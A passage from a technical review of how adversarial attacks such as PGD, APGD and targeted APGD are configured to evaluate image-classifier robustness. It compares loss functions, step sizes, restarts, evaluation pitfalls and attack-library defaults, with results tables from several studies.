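The other two large gaps, 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.76 on ImageNet, come from defences that mix the outputs of two classifiers. Logit scale may still be affecting these results. MIFPE, Yu and Xu's version of cross-entropy that rescales the logits for each image, lowered robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 mixture from 74.96% to 68.96%, slightly below the 69.52% obtained with the margin loss. On the ImageNet mixture it closed about two thirds of the gap. I would not count either gap as a clean test of gradient direction.

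Cross-entropy found more adversarial examples than the margin loss on only two of the classifiers that Antoniou and colleagues tested, and tied on one. All three were trained with ordinary adversarial training or a faster version of it. Perhaps these classifiers are more confident than those trained with newer methods, which would make the gradients of the two losses more similar, but nobody has checked this.

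The optimiser also affects the gap between the two losses. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison on six classifiers with Adam instead of sign steps. Both losses found fewer adversarial examples, and the drop was larger for cross-entropy. On one ImageNet classifier, the margin loss's lead grew from 0.33 points to 1.46.

### The 2026 comparison with DLR

The most recent comparison uses the DLR loss, the margin divided by a gap between logits, so its results may not apply to the plain margin. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked adversarially trained WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers. The results below are for the 28-layer version, with 100 steps and a single restart per attack. The times are for one H100 GPU.

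| Dataset and budget | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 70.28% (272 s) | 68.23% (276 s) | 67.29% (1,938 s) |
| SVHN, L∞ 8/255 | 68.27% (732 s) | 66.21% (739 s) | 64.02% (4,965 s) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.06% (213 s) | 39.59% (216 s) | 38.81% (1,241 s) |
| Tiny ImageNet, L∞ 8/255 | 37.43% (648 s) | 32.52% (647 s) | 31.28% (3,294 s) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 84.45% (283 s) | 83.86% (289 s) | 83.63% (2,339 s) |

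DLR finds more adversarial examples than cross-entropy, by about two points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of house-number photographs) and by 4.5 to 4.9 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The two losses have almost identical running times.

Under the L2 budget the lead is only 0.59 points, partly because fewer images can be successfully attacked within this budget. Targeted APGD lowered accuracy by 11.5 points there, compared with 25.2 under L-infinity, so cross-entropy had fewer adversarial examples to miss. It also missed a smaller share of them, achieving 93% of the targeted attack's reduction under L2 and 88% under L-infinity. This is a little surprising, since cross-entropy failed under an L2 budget in Robey and colleagues' linear example. The two budgets differ too much in size for the comparison to be conclusive, but it gives no sign that such failures are common on these classifiers.

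Xie and colleagues attacked what appear to be the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers and got almost the same results. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy under attack at 70.19% on CIFAR-10 and 44.09% on CIFAR-100, while APGD with DLR left it at 68.17% and 39.60%. APGD with the plain margin left it at 68.18% and 39.63%, so the choice between DLR and the plain margin makes no practical difference on these classifiers.

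Elsewhere, the plain margin loss is the better choice. With PGD, it was stronger than DLR on all 25 classifiers from Antoniou and colleagues, by up to 1.5 points, and on 28 of the 29 from Xie and colleagues. The exception may be a misprint, because PGD with the margin loss left 67.87% accuracy, a point more than APGD with the same loss, while the two attacks give nearly equal results on every similar classifier. On the ImageNet classifiers from Xie and colleagues, DLR was weaker than cross-entropy on 8 out of 11. DLR's altered direction seems to make the attack slightly weaker here.

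### Switching losses during the attack

Two losses can give the same robust accuracy even when their attacks succeed on different images. Antoniou and colleagues found an ImageNet classifier on which cross-entropy and the margin loss each reduced robust accuracy to 32.64%. When they ran cross-entropy for 50 steps and then the margin loss for another 50, robust accuracy fell to 30.00%.

This combination beat both single losses on all 25 classifiers, with the same total number of steps. Compared with the better single loss, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues later tried a similar alternating attack on their 29 classifiers, and it beat cross-entropy, DLR and the margin on every one. Switching between the margin and DLR did not help, presumably because their directions are so similar.

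Further tests on the 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers help to explain the gain. These are the average reductions compared with the better single loss, with 100 steps in total each time:

| How the attack used its 100 steps | Average reduction (points) |
|---|---|
| Margin for 50 steps, then cross-entropy for 50 | 0.65 |
| Separate 50-step runs, counting a success by either | 0.77 |
| Cross-entropy for 50 steps, then margin for 50 | 1.05 |

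Most of the benefit comes from using both losses. Two separate runs, each half as long and starting from the unaltered image, achieve nearly three quarters of it. The rest depends on continuing with the second loss from where the first stopped, and on using them in the right order. Starting with cross-entropy was better on all 15 classifiers, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Adding the two losses together with fixed weights was worse than switching between them, for both sets of weights that Antoniou and colleagues tried.

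They also measured how far the image moved at each step. With a single loss, the movements shrank as the run went on. They suddenly grew after a switch to the other loss, which suggests that changing the loss can free a stalled attack. That would help whichever loss came first, and both orders beat the single losses.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity applied the idea to APGD, but with a far shorter first stage. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy only for the single gradient computed during initialisation, then uses DLR in the main loop. Variant B reverses the losses, and Variant A+ adds a few special steps at the start of Variant A's main loop.

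| 28-layer classifier, L∞ 8/255 | APGD-DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 69.55% |
| SVHN | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 67.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 43.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 36.45% |

Variant A+ comes within 0.15 points of targeted APGD on three of these datasets and within 0.7 on SVHN, and it takes about as long as an ordinary APGD run. Variant B is slightly better than cross-entropy alone but worse than DLR alone.

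The first gradient can matter a lot in APGD because the first step has size 2ε, which is enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The first gradient therefore sends almost every pixel to one end of that range, and the later, smaller steps start from there.

The code may also contribute to the improvement. APGD adjusts its step size partly by comparing the current loss with the best value so far. Cross-entropy is always positive, whereas DLR is never positive for a correctly classified image. If the code keeps the initial cross-entropy value as the best so far, no DLR value can exceed it until the attack succeeds, and the step size may shrink sooner than intended. The paper does not specify whether Variant A resets this value. Antoniou and colleagues' plain PGD used a fixed step size, so early shrinking cannot explain its better results with cross-entropy first.

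Variant A+ seems to make the early steps even less committed to one rival. It picks the class t with the tenth-highest logit and tries to increase

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_y - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

where $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the third- and fourth-highest logits. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from class t. The numerator alone would push it towards the true class, which is no use to an attacker. But differentiating the whole ratio shows that, for a correctly classified image, it rises when the true class's logit falls and when the third- and fourth-highest logits rise. These steps therefore promote the second and third strongest rivals before DLR takes over and promotes the first.

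These results suggest that an attack should consider several wrong classes while the true class is far ahead, then concentrate on one as the image nears the decision boundary. But the order has only a modest effect, and the experiments measured it by comparing whole attacks, without following individual images to check whether the early steps changed the final predicted class.

### The probability margin

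Some losses shift their weight towards the strongest rival without an explicit switch. One is the margin between probabilities, which Carlini and Wagner had tried in a different attack with poor results:

$$L_{\text{pm}} = p_m - p_y$$

Like the logit margin, it is positive exactly when the strongest wrong class m has overtaken the true class y. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, used it in a PGD attack with an extra term:

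$$L = p_m - p_y + \lambda \,\| p(x') - p(x) \|_2^2$$

The extra term rewards any change in the classifier's probabilities, and its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most. The attack reduces λ to zero as it runs, so by the end the loss is the margin alone. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, one run reduced accuracy to 50.04%, compared with 51.78% for APGD-CE and 53.03% for APGD-DLR. In a test on another classifier, the probability margin also produced a stronger attack than the logit margin.

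Antoniou and colleagues suspect that this guided attack works partly because its loss changes during the run. With the same step-size schedule, their attack, which switches between the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, did better than the guided attack on 11 of 15 classifiers and equally well on two. Most of the differences were below 0.2 points, so the result is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

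Xie and colleagues returned to the probability margin four years later and showed how it relates to the other losses. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{pm}} = p_y \nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} + p_m \nabla_x \log p_m$$

The first part is the untargeted cross-entropy gradient, and the second raises the probability of the highest-scoring wrong class. The logit margin's gradient is the sum of the same two gradients with equal weights.

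The directions are easier to compare if we look at how each loss divides its upward push among the wrong classes. Let $d = p_y - p_m$ be the true class's lead in probability over the most likely wrong class. Expanding the gradient shows that, compared with cross-entropy, the probability margin multiplies the weight of the most likely wrong class relative to every other wrong class by $(1+d)/d$. This factor is close to 2 when the classifier is confident in the true class, 3 when $d$ is 0.5, and 11 when $d$ is 0.1. It grows without limit as the image approaches the boundary, where the direction becomes that of the logit margin.

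For the two sets of logits used earlier, with the true class first, the strongest rival gets these shares:

| Loss | Logits (8, 2, 1) | Logits (3, 2.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Probability margin | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| MIFPE | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 1 |

Xie and colleagues tested 29 classifiers with both PGD and APGD. With either attack, the probability margin loss gave lower robust accuracy on every classifier than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin. The difference from the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points.

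Under PGD, MIFPE did better still, beating the probability margin on 28 of the 29 classifiers, usually by about half a point, and the logit margin on the same 28. Because MIFPE is a form of cross-entropy, its success suggests that averaging over the wrong classes is not a weakness in itself, as long as the average narrows to one class near the boundary. Of the four losses, MIFPE also weights the wrong classes most evenly at the start, which fits the advice to consider several classes early on.

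Xie and colleagues' full attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), adds a first stage of 25 steps and a step size that shrinks within each stage. In a single run, the first stage maximises $-p_y$. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, so the two gradients have the same sign. PMA is therefore another attack that starts with cross-entropy PGD, which it runs for 25 steps before switching to the probability margin.

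On every classifier, PMA's results came within 0.4 points of those from AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks. On 10,000 web photographs, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. PMA still calculates probabilities, however, so an evaluator who suspects that a classifier produces very large logits should also run an attack with the logit-margin loss.

### Attacking each wrong class in turn

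Targeted APGD gave the lowest accuracy in every row of the 2026 comparison. Gowal and colleagues had already argued for this approach, which runs a separate attack toward each wrong class. A class that initially ranks third therefore gets as many steps as the one that ranks second.

This lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 44.03%, from the 45.8% they had measured with 20 steps of PGD. It lowered the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier to 88.36% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Both results ranked first on the classifiers' public leaderboards at the time.

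A multi-targeted attack needs one run per target, so covering every wrong class takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Sriramanan and colleagues object that this scales badly, and their own multi-targeted attack covers only the five most likely wrong classes. Xie and colleagues use nine targets on every dataset, which leaves out 99% of the wrong classes on ImageNet.

In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, targeted APGD took five to eight times as long as an untargeted run. That is about how long nine targets should take if the code drops each image as soon as one target succeeds. Dropping images this way would also explain why the ratio was lowest on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack succeeds on many images early, and highest under the L2 budget, where most images remain until the last target.

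A good untargeted attack can recover most of the benefit. One run of the guided attack came within 0.4 points of a five-target attack on all ten classifiers that Sriramanan and colleagues tested, with a fifth of the steps. Because two of the papers attacked what seem to be the same 28-layer classifiers, their results can go in one table:

| Attack | Tested by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
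| Cross-entropy, APGD | Xie and colleagues | 70.19% | 44.09% |
| Logit margin, APGD | Xie and colleagues | 68.18% | 39.63% |
| DLR, APGD | Xie and colleagues | 68.17% | 39.60% |
| Probability margin, APGD | Xie and colleagues | 68.00% | 39.34% |
| MIFPE, PGD | Xie and colleagues | 67.51% | 39.05% |
| Alternating losses, PGD | Xie and colleagues | 67.46% | 39.07% |
| Variant A+ | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 67.44% | 38.94% |
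| PMA | Xie and colleagues | 67.33% | 38.92% |
| Targeted APGD | Al-Najjar and Jelasity | 67.29% | 38.81% |

The last five attacks are within 0.3 points of one another, even though the targeted attack takes several times as long as any other. Replacing cross-entropy with any margin loss matters far more than the choice among these five. Targeted runs can still find adversarial examples that the others miss. When Xie and colleagues added targeted APGD to PMA, accuracy on their CIFAR-10 classifiers fell by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points.

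### The number of classes

Cross-entropy does not seem to fall consistently further behind as the number of classes grows. In the 2026 results, DLR's lead roughly doubles between the two datasets with ten classes and the two with 100 and 200, which may be because cross-entropy averages over more competing classes. But on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, cross-entropy and the plain margin loss perform almost equally.

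It helps to measure each loss against a stronger attack instead of against the other. The table gives the median amount by which PGD with each loss overestimated robust accuracy in Xie and colleagues' tests, taking AutoAttack's result as the reference:

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.90 points | 0.95 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.29 points | 1.37 points |
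| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.33 points | 2.16 points |

The margin's error grows steadily, while cross-entropy's rises and then falls. The near tie on ImageNet therefore reflects a worse result for the margin, which makes sense if the highest-scoring wrong class at the start is less often the right one to target when there are 999 wrong classes. Xie and colleagues also note that the probability margin gains more on datasets with more classes, with a median advantage over the logit margin of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet. In Sriramanan and colleagues' tests, using several targets helped clearly on ImageNet but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

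This explanation is an inference, because no one has varied the number of classes alone. The ImageNet tests used half the budget of the CIFAR tests and mostly different kinds of network. The choice of images can also change the gap. On one ImageNet classifier, the margin loss led by 0.98 points on the standard test images and by 5.34 on web photographs, where Xie and colleagues counted any change in the classifier's prediction as a success. A direct test would train one architecture on 10, 50 and 100 classes from the same dataset and attack all three with the same budget.

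## Step size, iterations, restarts and the choice of final image

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a median of 1.4 points. Other PGD settings can have a much larger effect. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one defence's robust accuracy from 48% to 7% by changing only the step size, the number of steps and the number of runs.

### The Ensemble Diversity defence

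Ensemble Diversity adds up the predictions of several small networks. Its training objective rewards the networks for spreading probability over the wrong classes in different ways, which should make adversarial examples harder to find. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.01.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training objective that would mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. Some published numbers also looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4% and an adversarially trained classifier only 27.8%. PGD, which starts from a random point, also found fewer adversarial examples than an otherwise identical attack that starts from the original image.

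The attacks used ten steps of ε/10, which may explain why the random start did worse. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most ε, just enough to take it from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. A pixel that starts at −ε and needs to go up only gets back to its original value. If every gradient kept its sign, the attack from the original image would leave every pixel ε away from its original value, while the attack from a random point would leave pixels 0.75ε away on average.

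Starting from the defence's own evaluation code and weights, Tramèr and colleagues made the attack stronger one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as published, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs of 250 steps | 7% |
| A different attack (B&B) | 5% |
| B&B repeated a few times | 0% |

They report no change of loss in any of the PGD runs. The largest single drop, 22 points, came from increasing the step size, which needed no extra computation. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of each setting, because the changes are cumulative. Fifty steps at the original step size would also have let every pixel cross its allowed range, and might have produced much of this drop.

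Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, but repeating the attack still did. For the last few images they used the B&B attack, introduced by Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and colleagues in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). Whereas PGD starts at or near the original image and moves outwards, B&B starts from a misclassified image well outside the budget and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Here the starting images came from PGD with a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the permitted one.

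Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, also reduced this defence's robust accuracy from 48% to 0%, using only PGD with 100 steps. This is not quite a replication, despite the matching 48%, because they used 100 test images and a budget of 0.031, about three times as large. The larger budget probably explains why they did not need a second kind of attack.

### Step size and number of steps

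A step size can be too large as well as too small. A sign step always moves a pixel by α, so the pixel cannot settle on a value between two steps. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by 3 brightness levels, and the step size is 2. The pixel goes from 0 to 2, then alternates between 4 and 2. A step size of 0.1 would get it much closer but would need 30 steps. Pixels that end at the edge of the budget don't have this problem, because projection holds them there. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 87% of pixel values were at the edge after seven sign steps. The oscillation therefore affects a minority of pixels, but it can affect whether an image near the decision boundary crosses it.

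Extra PGD steps eventually stop helping. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at the very small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. PGD-1000 may be no stronger than PGD-50 if the step size is wrong for the classifier.

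The best step size depends on the classifier. On Wang and Zhang's model, for example, steps of 2ε worked far better than steps of ε/10. Such long steps are a crude way to search for a maximum, and Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking where they work best. Long steps plausibly help there because they carry the image past small irregularities in the loss that trap an attack with smaller steps.

Comparing attacks by their number of steps also ignores how much computation each step takes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, instead limits the number of forward and backward passes through the classifier, and counts restarts towards the limit. Counted this way, the original attack on Ensemble Diversity took 20 passes per image, and three runs of 250 steps took up to 1,500.

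### Random starts and restarts

With a random start, the attack takes a different path on each run and can end at a different final image. Without some randomness, repeating an attack on a deterministic classifier gives the same result.

If each run has a probability q of fooling the classifier on a particular image, and the runs are independent, then the probability that at least one of R runs succeeds is

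$$1 - (1 - q)^R$$

If each run independently succeeds on an image with probability q = 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% with three runs and 89% with ten. Restarts change nothing when q is 0 or 1, so they help most on images where the attack sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeated random starts can raise the success rate by 10% or more. On the Ensemble Diversity defense, restarts broke about 30% of the images that had survived one long run, although adding more iterations had stopped helping. Restarts probably help less against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, since 100,000 random starts on an image led to almost the same final loss.

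The evaluator has to combine the runs image by image. Suppose two runs each leave 40 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 30 images survive both. The robust accuracy is then 30%. Averaging the runs, or reporting the better one, gives 40% and ignores the 10 additional images that the second run broke.

### The last image or any successful one

PGD may find an image that fools the classifier at step 60 but end at step 100 with one that doesn't. If the code tests only the last image, it counts the attack as a failure even though an earlier image succeeded. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image.

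They measured how often this happened by checking every image along the attack's path. It never happened on an undefended or an adversarially trained classifier, but it did on two defences with noisy losses. One of these, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the predictions jump. Its accuracy under the original attack was 67%, and on 23% of the images the attack had found an adversarial example and then dropped it. If both percentages refer to the same 100 images, keeping those examples would have lowered the accuracy to 44% with no extra steps.

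The other defence applies random transformations to each image before classifying it. Against it, the attack lost an earlier success on 33% of images, while the measured accuracy was 32%. With a deterministic classifier and the same set of images, the share of lost successes could not exceed the accuracy. The discrepancy probably comes from the randomness, since the same image can be misclassified on one pass and classified correctly on the next. Evaluators of randomised defences should therefore retest saved images with fresh random draws to avoid counting chance misclassifications as successes.

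Saving successful images adds almost no computation, because the forward pass that gives the gradient also gives the prediction. The code should check whether the classifier gets an image wrong, rather than rely on loss alone, when deciding whether to save it. With cross-entropy, though not with the margin loss, keeping only the image with the highest loss could discard a success found at another step.

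### How APGD sets its own step size

APGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Croce and Hein describe the early part of a run as exploration of the whole budget and the later part as a local search around the best image so far. Under an L-infinity budget, a run works as follows:

1. **First step.** The attack takes a sign step of size 2ε and projects the result back into the budget.
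2. **Momentum.** From then on, it combines each new step with the previous movement. It first computes the image that an ordinary PGD step would give, $z = \text{Proj}(x_t + \alpha_t \, \text{sign}(\nabla L))$, and then moves to

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$$

3. **Best image.** Whenever the loss exceeds its highest value so far, the code saves the image.
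4. **Checkpoints.** At fixed points in the run, the code decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. The next interval is 19% of the run, and each later one is three points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
5. **Halving.** The code halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged.
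6. **Return.** After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the best image and continues from there.

Momentum can keep a single change in the gradient's sign from moving a pixel to the opposite edge of its allowed range. For example, suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and the first step has moved a pixel from 0 to +8. If the gradient then changes sign, an ordinary step of 16 would move the pixel to −8, while a step with momentum would move it to 8 − 12 + 2 = −2.

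The best-loss rule catches a case that the 75% rule misses. An attack could raise the loss for three steps, lose that gain on the fourth, and repeat this indefinitely. The loss would rise in exactly 75% of the steps, enough to keep the step size under the 75% rule, but the attack would make no progress.

APGD users don't have to choose a step size or a schedule for reducing it. Croce and Hein fixed the momentum, the 75% threshold and the rule for placing checkpoints in advance, and describe the number of steps as the only free parameter. The number of steps also determines when the checkpoints occur. A 1,000-step run has its first checkpoint at step 220, so its first 100 steps differ from a 100-step run. In their tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached higher values by the end.

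They compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes, on 43 classifiers. APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 classifiers with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The comparison is demanding because an evaluator would have to run all six to know which was best. APGD's average gain over the most reliable fixed setting, momentum with steps of ε/4, was 0.8 points for cross-entropy, 1.0 for the margin loss and 1.9 for DLR. APGD mostly lost on the defences where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

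The user still has to choose the loss, the number of restarts and whether to target particular classes. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on one of the detectors from Yu and colleagues' defence, whose original attack had omitted the sign. APGD left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. No choice of step size can make up for a gradient that points in a useless direction. On k-Winners-Take-All, APGD left 35% accuracy with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR, while a PGD attack that averaged gradients over 2,000 nearby random points left 9%.

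### Wrong inputs and the wrong model mode

An attack with good settings can still mismeasure robustness if the code around it changes the image or the classifier. For example, applying the budget after the classifier's input standardisation, an error described earlier, can shrink a nominal 8/255 to 2/255. Ensemble Diversity's published results give a rough idea of the effect of budget size, with accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 and 30.4% at 0.02.

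Clipping standardised pixel values to the range 0 to 1 is also a mistake, but it has the opposite effect. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, standardised values run from −2 to 2, so the clipping changes every pixel darker than 0.5 to 0.5 and every pixel brighter than 0.75 to 0.75. The classifier then fails on images far outside the budget, and the reported accuracy is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy. Making standardisation the classifier's first layer avoids both mistakes.

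The classifier also has to receive inputs in the range it was trained on. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) reports that an earlier robustness study of networks that estimate motion between video frames had scaled the inputs to between −1 and 1, although training had used a range of 0 to 1 with the average colour subtracted. Correcting this substantially reduced the error of two networks, with and without an attack. One of them, FlowNetC, was still vulnerable, with an average error of 16.18 before the attack and 30.03 after it, so the earlier study's conclusion still held.

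Batch normalisation causes a less visible problem. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using a mean and a variance. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) explains that the layers compute both from the current batch during training, but use values saved from the training set during testing. If the evaluator forgets to switch the model to test mode, the model's prediction for one image depends on which other images are in the batch.

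Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, measured the effect of using batch statistics at test time:

| Dataset and budget | Unaltered images, saved statistics | Unaltered images, batch statistics | PGD, saved statistics | PGD, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
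| ImageNet, 0.008 | 62.7% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 19.0% |

Awais and colleagues did this on purpose, to argue that the saved statistics make networks vulnerable. An evaluator who did it by accident would not catch the mistake with the usual check that the model has loaded correctly, because accuracy on unaltered images barely changes on MNIST and rises slightly on ImageNet. The exact sizes of the gains are less certain, because an accuracy of 23.1% under attack on CIFAR-10 looks high for a network without adversarial training. This suggests that the attack had not converged, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

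*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that larger batches produced weaker adversarial examples, whether the code averaged or summed the loss over the batch. The size of the effect varied with the model and the attack. Averaging alone should not weaken an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, so if such an attack weakens with larger batches on a model in test mode, rounding is a possible cause.

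### Differences in training are differences in the model

The settings described so far affect how robustness is measured without changing the classifier's weights. Adversarial training has its own step size, random start and batch-normalisation mode, and changing those produces a different classifier, whose actual robustness may be higher or lower.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the training code of two well-known methods. TRADES used a weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) of 0.0002, a random start drawn from a normal distribution, and batch normalisation in test mode while generating adversarial examples. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, a uniform random start and training mode. In Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, these slight differences could change robust accuracy by about 5 points.

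Most of that seems to come from weight decay. For a 34-layer WideResNet, with everything else fixed, they found:

| Weight decay | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Every row uses the same attacks, so the gaps between rows reflect the models. The gaps between the last two columns are almost as large, but they come from the measurement. Comparing one model's PGD result with another's AutoAttack result could therefore hide a benefit of better training or show one that doesn't exist.

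The effect of a setting such as the batch-normalisation mode can depend on whether it is changed during training or at test time. When Pang and colleagues changed the mode used to generate adversarial examples during training, accuracy under PGD changed by less than 0.6 points on all six architectures they tried. Using batch statistics at test time raised accuracy under PGD by 62 points on MNIST.

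A weak test can also understate how much a change in training reduces robustness. Pang and colleagues tried stopping the training attack early on some images. For a ResNet-18, one version of this shortcut raised accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.4 points, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points.

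## Attack libraries compared with authors' own code

An author who writes PGD from scratch has to settle all the details described so far, and papers seldom list every choice. Attack libraries offer a shared public implementation. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) said they released *Foolbox* because the code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single deep learning framework, and because implementations of the same attack differed in so many details that their results were not directly comparable.

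Public code lets other people find mistakes and gives an attack's name a fixed meaning. The original Foolbox had an Iterative Gradient Attack and an Iterative Gradient Sign Attack, which differ only in whether they take the sign of the gradient. If Yu and colleagues had named one of these as the attack on their detector, readers would have known whether it took the sign without reading the code.

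A library's version of an attack may not be the one readers expect, though. FGSM normally takes one step of size ε, but Foolbox's version searched for the smallest step that fooled the classifier, because Rauber and colleagues wanted to measure the smallest successful change. An older Foolbox documentation page, *Gradient-based attacks*, says its iterative attack could run a similar search over the budget and step size together. With the search switched on, the user's ε was only a starting value. Anyone who treated it as a limit and counted every success without measuring the change could report a robust accuracy that was too low.

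Rauber and colleagues ask users to report the Foolbox version with their results, as well as the images, attacks, non-default settings, success criterion and distance measure they used. Any change to Foolbox that can affect benchmark results gets at least a new minor version number (the second of three), so results for two models are comparable only if the first two numbers of the Foolbox versions match. Such changes can be large. Foolbox raised the default number of steps in its DDN attack, which looks for the smallest successful L2 change, from 10 to 100.

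### What the defaults do

An evaluator who runs a library's attack without choosing settings gets the defaults, which differ between libraries. The table compares the PGD defaults of Torchattacks, Foolbox and Captum, a PyTorch library mainly for interpreting models. The Foolbox row is for its L2 attack.

| Library | Norm | Step size | Steps | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | L∞ | 2/255 | 10 | On |
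| Foolbox | L2 | 0.025 × ε | 50 | On |
| Captum | L∞ | User must choose | User must choose | Off |

By default, Torchattacks uses a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, which are enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. If the user changes only the budget, the step size stays at 2/255. At a budget of 16/255, the allowed range is 32 brightness levels wide, but ten steps cover only 20. At 1/255, one step is as wide as the whole range, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient ends each step at an edge.

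Foolbox avoids this problem by tying the step size to ε. But its 50 steps add up to 1.25ε, and two points in an L2 ball of radius ε can be 2ε apart. If the random start is drawn uniformly from the ball, it will almost always lie near the edge, because that is where nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is. Two random points near the edge are typically about 1.41ε apart, so the default run may be too short to reach the best image from a typical start, even if every step goes straight towards it.

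Captum's default limits on pixel values are minus and plus infinity. Unless the user sets them, the code does not clip the result to the valid range, so the attack can use pixel values that no real image has.

Torchattacks runs APGD with cross-entropy, one restart and ten steps by default, while the experiments described earlier mostly used 100 steps. In a ten-step run, most of APGD's checkpoints are one or two steps apart. A single step that fails to raise the loss can then halve the step size, so the attack has few steps to explore before it begins its local search.

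### Code that people copy and edit

Authors' own attack code often starts as a copy of someone else's. Two GitHub scripts called *pgd attack* describe the attack in identical words but have different options. One uses cross-entropy and no random start by default, and has a confidence constant κ of 0. The other requires the user to choose the loss and the starting point, and its margin loss has a fixed constant of 50, so the attack keeps increasing the margin until a wrong class leads by 50 logits. With a fixed budget this constant should matter little, as explained earlier, but a reader who knows one script could easily assume that the other behaves the same way.

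Library code also gets copied into other projects. CleverHans, one of the oldest attack libraries, lets users supply their own loss function for PGD and documents three norms: L1, L2 and L-infinity. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent* is another project's copy of a PyTorch version. The copy's documentation also lists all three norms, but its code stops with an error for L1, with a note that the inner step may not suit that norm. This is much safer than running an unsuitable attack, but a later correction to CleverHans would not reach the copy unless someone transferred it.

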